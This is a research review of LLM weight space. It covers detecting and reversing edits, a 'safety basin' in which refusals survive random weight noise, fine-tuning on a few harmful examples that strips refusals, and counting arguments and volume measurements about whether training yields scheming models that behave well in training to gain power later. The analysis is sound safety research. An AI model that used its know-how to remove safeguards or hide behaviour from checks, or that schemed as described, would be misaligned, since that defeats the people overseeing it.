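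Inspecting the weights avoids having to guess the right prompt. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the changed weights to identify the answer an edit had inserted, with up to 99% accuracy. They also reversed up to 94% of edits. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, two common methods for changing facts in a model. Switching off one fixed subset of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits they had not used to choose that subset.

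These results may not carry over to the most selective edits. Sutton and colleagues point out that ROME and MEMIT slightly change how the model internally processes every input, while a stealth edit is almost inactive until its trigger appears. Holmov and colleagues' success also depends on different edits sharing a mechanism, which an attacker could try to avoid.

Comparing a model's weights with those of a trusted copy will reveal any later change, including one that affects only a single prompt. The comparison can't reveal a hidden response already present in the trusted copy.

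## Random weight changes, fine-tuning and the volume of weight space

The weights of a mid-sized language model are a point in a space of about 7 billion dimensions. Some researchers use the size of this space to explain why refusals survive random changes to the weights. Others argue that training will probably produce a model with the wrong goals, because such models vastly outnumber those with the right goals.

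### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, and added α times the result to the weights, so at α = 0.25 the change is a quarter as long as the weights. For values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, they sent the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and counted every reply without a known refusal phrase as harmful.

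All four models kept refusing up to some value of α, beyond which their refusals collapsed. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals survive the safety basin. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than for the 7-billion-weight one.

Counting refusal phrases misclassifies gibberish as harmful, because gibberish contains no such phrases. Llama-2-7B wrote gibberish at α = ±0.5, but in the direction tested it stayed fluent up to about ±0.4. At α = −0.25, it solved a word problem correctly and also gave guidelines for creating a computer virus. Measuring safety with a separate classifier instead gave the same basin shape.

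Peng and colleagues compare models using a score called VISAGE, which is 100 minus the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over α and three random directions. The score was 90 for Llama-3, 85 for Llama-2, 82 for Mistral and between 73 and 77 for Vicuna. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's request. Removing the system prompt from an older version of Mistral lowered its score from 74 to 21.

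### Ten harmful examples

Fine-tuning on very little data removed the refusals. Peng and colleagues trained two of the models for five passes over a few harmful examples, then sent them 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Harmful replies before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

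When they mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, the rates stayed at 0.2% and 1.3%. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves refusals as long as it stays inside the basin. They also argue that VISAGE predicts the risk from fine-tuning, since Llama-2 has the higher score and resisted slightly better. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only two models and both lost most of their refusals.

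Random changes did not reveal this damage for the same reason that random noise misses an attack on a picture. With 7 billion weights, a random change moves the model along any one direction by only about 1/84,000 of the change's length. At α = 0.25, a random change therefore moves the model along the fine-tuning direction by about 3 millionths of the weights' length. Fine-tuning that changes the weights by 0.1% of their length moves the model over 300 times as far in that direction.

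Testing more random directions hardly helps, because they nearly all give the same result. Suppose the safe region is an ellipsoid centred on the model, with half-widths R₁ to R_d along its axes. In a random direction, the distance r to its edge is given by

1/r² ≈ the average of 1/Rᵢ² over all d axes

If the region's half-width is 0.3 times the weights' length along almost every axis but only 0.001 times along 1,500 of them, r is still 0.297. Almost every random direction would give this figure, but a change along one of the 1,500 narrow axes leaves the region after about 1/300 of that distance.

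Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for the most damaging direction in weight space for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Moving the weights along that direction destroyed the models' refusals and their abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge at the smallest step plotted.

They also followed three fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction towards an official fine-tuned version of the same model behaved much like a random one. The direction produced by one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had a narrower basin with steeper edges. Along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples, refusals collapsed quickly while the other abilities stayed intact.

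### How flat the basin is

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues show with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the AdvBench score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Testing 44 random directions without a failure is enough to establish such a result. The guarantee is average-case, so it doesn't cover the directions in which training moves the weights.

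*AsFT* (2025) presents a method for keeping fine-tuning inside the basin. It formally defines the basin as the set of steps along two random directions for which the attack success rate is at or below a set threshold, and this definition has the same limitation.

The floor of the basin looks flat partly because of how researchers score replies. A refusal can become less probable and the model will still refuse every time, until another reply becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored replies as right or wrong, but a smooth slope when they measured probabilities. They argue that scoring explains only part of the flatness, because inside the basin the wording often changes while the final answer stays correct.

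Safety does not stay constant near the trained weights in every model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that adding noise to the weights or rounding them to fewer bits made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with more harmful requests. Coarser rounding of both weights and activations, to 4 bits, caused a larger increase. An extra stage of training made the model more robust to most of these changes.

Other training methods can widen the basin. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights while pretraining a small GPT-2 model. The model tolerated more random noise and lost less of its ability when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method gave a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B a VISAGE score of 56.1, well above those of three alternatives. A higher VISAGE score doesn't by itself show that a model resists harmful fine-tuning,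 since the score averages over random directions.

Random weight changes can even improve safety when an attack depends on the exact weights. Peng and colleagues tested slightly perturbed versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna on jailbreak prompts that earlier attacks had optimised against the original models. The perturbed versions resisted many of these prompts, although the Llama-2 test used only six. The researchers note that an attacker could respond by optimising a prompt against several perturbed copies at once.

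### A certificate for fine-tuning

Randomized smoothing can turn a basin into a worst-case guarantee. Chen and colleagues apply it to the weights instead of the input. Suppose a model's average safety score is p under weight noise with standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance of less than the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), the average score under the same noise stays above one half. Their example for Qwen2.5-7B uses σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.0038.

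This radius is far too small to cover ordinary fine-tuning. Common training methods move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one step over 7 billion weights has a length of about 0.8, more than 200 times the certified radius. The added noise has a length of about 250. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and it applies only if someone adds noise to the fine-tuned weights, which an attacker has no reason to do.

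### Random changes that improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many small random changes to a large model's weights improve its performance on some task. They used noise with σ = 0.001 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger models had a higher share of helpful changes. Changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others, and this specialisation also increased with size.

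One training method draws 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard methods on models of up to 8 billion weights, though part of the gain came from better answer formatting. Answering each question requires running all 50 models.

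*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per noise level on school mathematics problems. In 12 of 18 models, at least one of the 20 best changes still helped on new problems. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random vector to the next-token scores. The gains from random weight changes may therefore come from shifts in the output, and do not necessarily mean that specialised models surround the original.

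Selecting the best of many random weight changes favors some directions over others, though much more weakly than following the gradient does. If a task score responds linearly to the weights, the best of 5,000 random changes has about 3.7 times the typical effect on the score, while a gradient step of the same length has about 84,000 times the typical effect. A basin measured with unselected noise may therefore not describe the selected changes, especially since improving one task often harms others.

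### Counting possible goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce a schemer, meaning a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training helps it pursue that goal later. So there are "more" schemers that score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

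Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long-term tasks.

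A simple vector model shows how a large space can produce such conclusions. Each dimension is a feature of the world that someone might care about, and the human goal is a vector u of length 1. When an AI with goal v moves the world a distance s along v, the improvement by human standards is s times the cosine between u and v. If both goals are random and there are 10,000 dimensions, the cosine is typically 0.01 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that it exceeds 0.5 is below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰.

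In this model, a random goal is nearly irrelevant to people rather than opposed to them. It becomes dangerous if the AI takes resources that people need, or if people want the rest of the world to stay roughly as it is.

The near-zero cosine depends on drawing the AI's goal at random. If training instead gives the AI the human goal plus a random error half as long, the cosine is about 0.89 in any dimension. But if every feature adds its own error of 0.01, the cosine falls from 0.71 with 10,000 features to 0.10 with a million.

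Even a direction that closely matches u can give a negative net benefit if the AI moves far enough along it. If movement perpendicular to u reduces the benefit by its squared length, moving a distance s along a direction with cosine 0.89 to u gives a net benefit of 0.89s − 0.2s², which is negative once s exceeds about 4.5.

### The objection from generalisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalise, even though trained networks do. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set perfectly. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right.

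A network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks were almost perfect in training but close to chance on new data, and many had weights close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% accuracy.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one chooses the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre, or its midpoint uniformly at random.

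Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate goal that training could set at random. They regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, which training shapes directly, and put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges adds that developers start from human data and earlier systems and search step by step, so the size of the space of possible minds is irrelevant. Gyges accepts that this doesn't make AI safe.

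Defenders of counting reply that it never required treating all goals as equally likely. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several commenters propose weighting goals by simplicity, or by how many settings of the network's weights produce them. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this kind of counting predicts that networks generalise. The commenters argue that under any reasonable weighting, most of the probability still falls on goals that people wouldn't want.

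A sceptical commenter asks what counting then contributes. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but the evidence still supports an estimate close to 0.6. The commenter also cites a 2023 experiment in which a network trained on a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training games corrected this. Many strange rules also fit those games, but the network learned none of them.

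The defenders answer that more examples can't correct a capable schemer, because a schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training. The coin-game AI was far too simple to do this. The defenders assume that the model can already plan and deceive, and one of them grants that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against scheming.

The dispute therefore depends on whether training selects goals directly or only selects behaviour that many goals could produce, which counting can't determine. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that if a very large network's weights were drawn at random, almost none of the superintelligent results would be friendly. The author replies that most random genomes that produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution produces legs repeatedly.

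### Measuring volume

Weight space at least has a natural measure, the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use it to estimate how likely a random draw is to behave almost exactly like a given trained network. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
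2. Find how far the weights can move in that direction before the network's predictions differ from the original by more than a small threshold. The difference is measured by relative entropy.
3. Repeat for many directions and convert the distances into a volume. For an ordinary volume, this means averaging the d-th powers of the distances.

This average is correct over infinitely many directions, but in practice it is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. Suppose, for example, that half of an ellipsoid's axes have a half-width of 1 and half have a half-width of 10. Its volume is that of a ball with a radius of √10, or 3.16, but the distance from its center to its surface in a random direction is about 1.41. For a network with 31 million weights, the resulting error is about 11 million orders of magnitude.

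The missing volume lies in rare directions that point mostly along the long axes, and no feasible number of random draws will find them. The same distance therefore gives far too low an estimate of the volume, even though it greatly overstates how far fine-tuning can safely go.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from gradient statistics that Adam, a common optimiser, already collects. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so a larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth. Nobody knows how much volume the improved method still misses.

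For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 orders of magnitude per weight. The volume shrank during training, as expected if a network that has learned more takes more information to describe.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and also trained the other to fail on a chosen set of pictures. At the end of training, the second network had the smaller volume, even when they measured it without those pictures. They hope such measurements could eventually help detect hidden behaviour, including scheming.

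This is the closest measured analogue of a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, and it counts against the idea that such models take up more of weight space. But the experimenters forced the network to fail in a particular way, which takes extra information to specify. A schemer might take less information to specify, because its goal could be almost anything.

### Whether training samples by volume

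Even exact volumes wouldn't give the probability that training produces one kind of network rather than another. For two sets of networks A and B that fit the training data, Scherlis and Belrose write the ratio of their probabilities as

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

A region's volume is its probability under the starting distribution. Its density is the average factor by which training raises or lowers the probability of weights in that region. A counting argument relies on the ratio of two regions' densities being close to 1, or at least much less extreme than the ratio of their volumes.

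That assumption is fragile in high dimension. With 31 million weights, a volume ratio of a million orders of magnitude corresponds to only an 8% difference in average width per dimension. A slight bias in the training method, repeated across all dimensions, could cancel the volume advantage.

The volume hypothesis is the claim that networks which generalise well occupy more volume in weight space, and that training finds them mainly for this reason. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared the functions found by training with those found by random sampling. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks from random starting points and counted how often each pattern of answers on test inputs appeared. The frequencies were close to those from random sampling, but not identical.

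Later experiments gave conflicting results. One group used at most 32 training examples and found that randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalised worse than trained ones. Another group used much more data and found that typical networks with low training error generalised about as well as trained ones, or better.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examined the range in between in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time and avoided accuracies it had already visited often. This let them reach rare networks and estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. For their basic design, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set with the accuracy that gradient descent reached.

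| Training images | Digits, random networks | Digits, trained | Clothing, random networks | Clothing, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training shrinks as the amount of data grows, which helps reconcile the earlier results. At 600 images, the advantage was still 5 to 14 percentage points across the three designs. The larger measurements took 274 to 645 hours each on several graphics cards, so the method is far from usable on a language model.

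*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that drawing weights at random until they fit the data generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. It also proves that, for wide models, this method generalises worse than gradient descent.

Networks that give equally good answers can also differ in robustness. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained by a standard method on modular arithmetic. After both kinds had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task and the trained ones about 75%. The trained networks were therefore less robust than typical ones.

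A volume argument about AI goals would be informative if the probability that training produces a goal were roughly proportional to that goal's volume in weight space. Researchers could test this with small networks. In the coin game, "run right" and "reach the coin" fit the original levels equally well, so they could train thousands of networks on those levels, count how often each rule emerges, and compare the frequencies with the measured volumes. If the frequencies matched the volumes across many such games, it would be justified to use volume to estimate how likely a goal is, though someone would still have to measure the volumes for the goals in question. If they didn't match, the details of training would be a better guide to a model's goals than the size of weight space.
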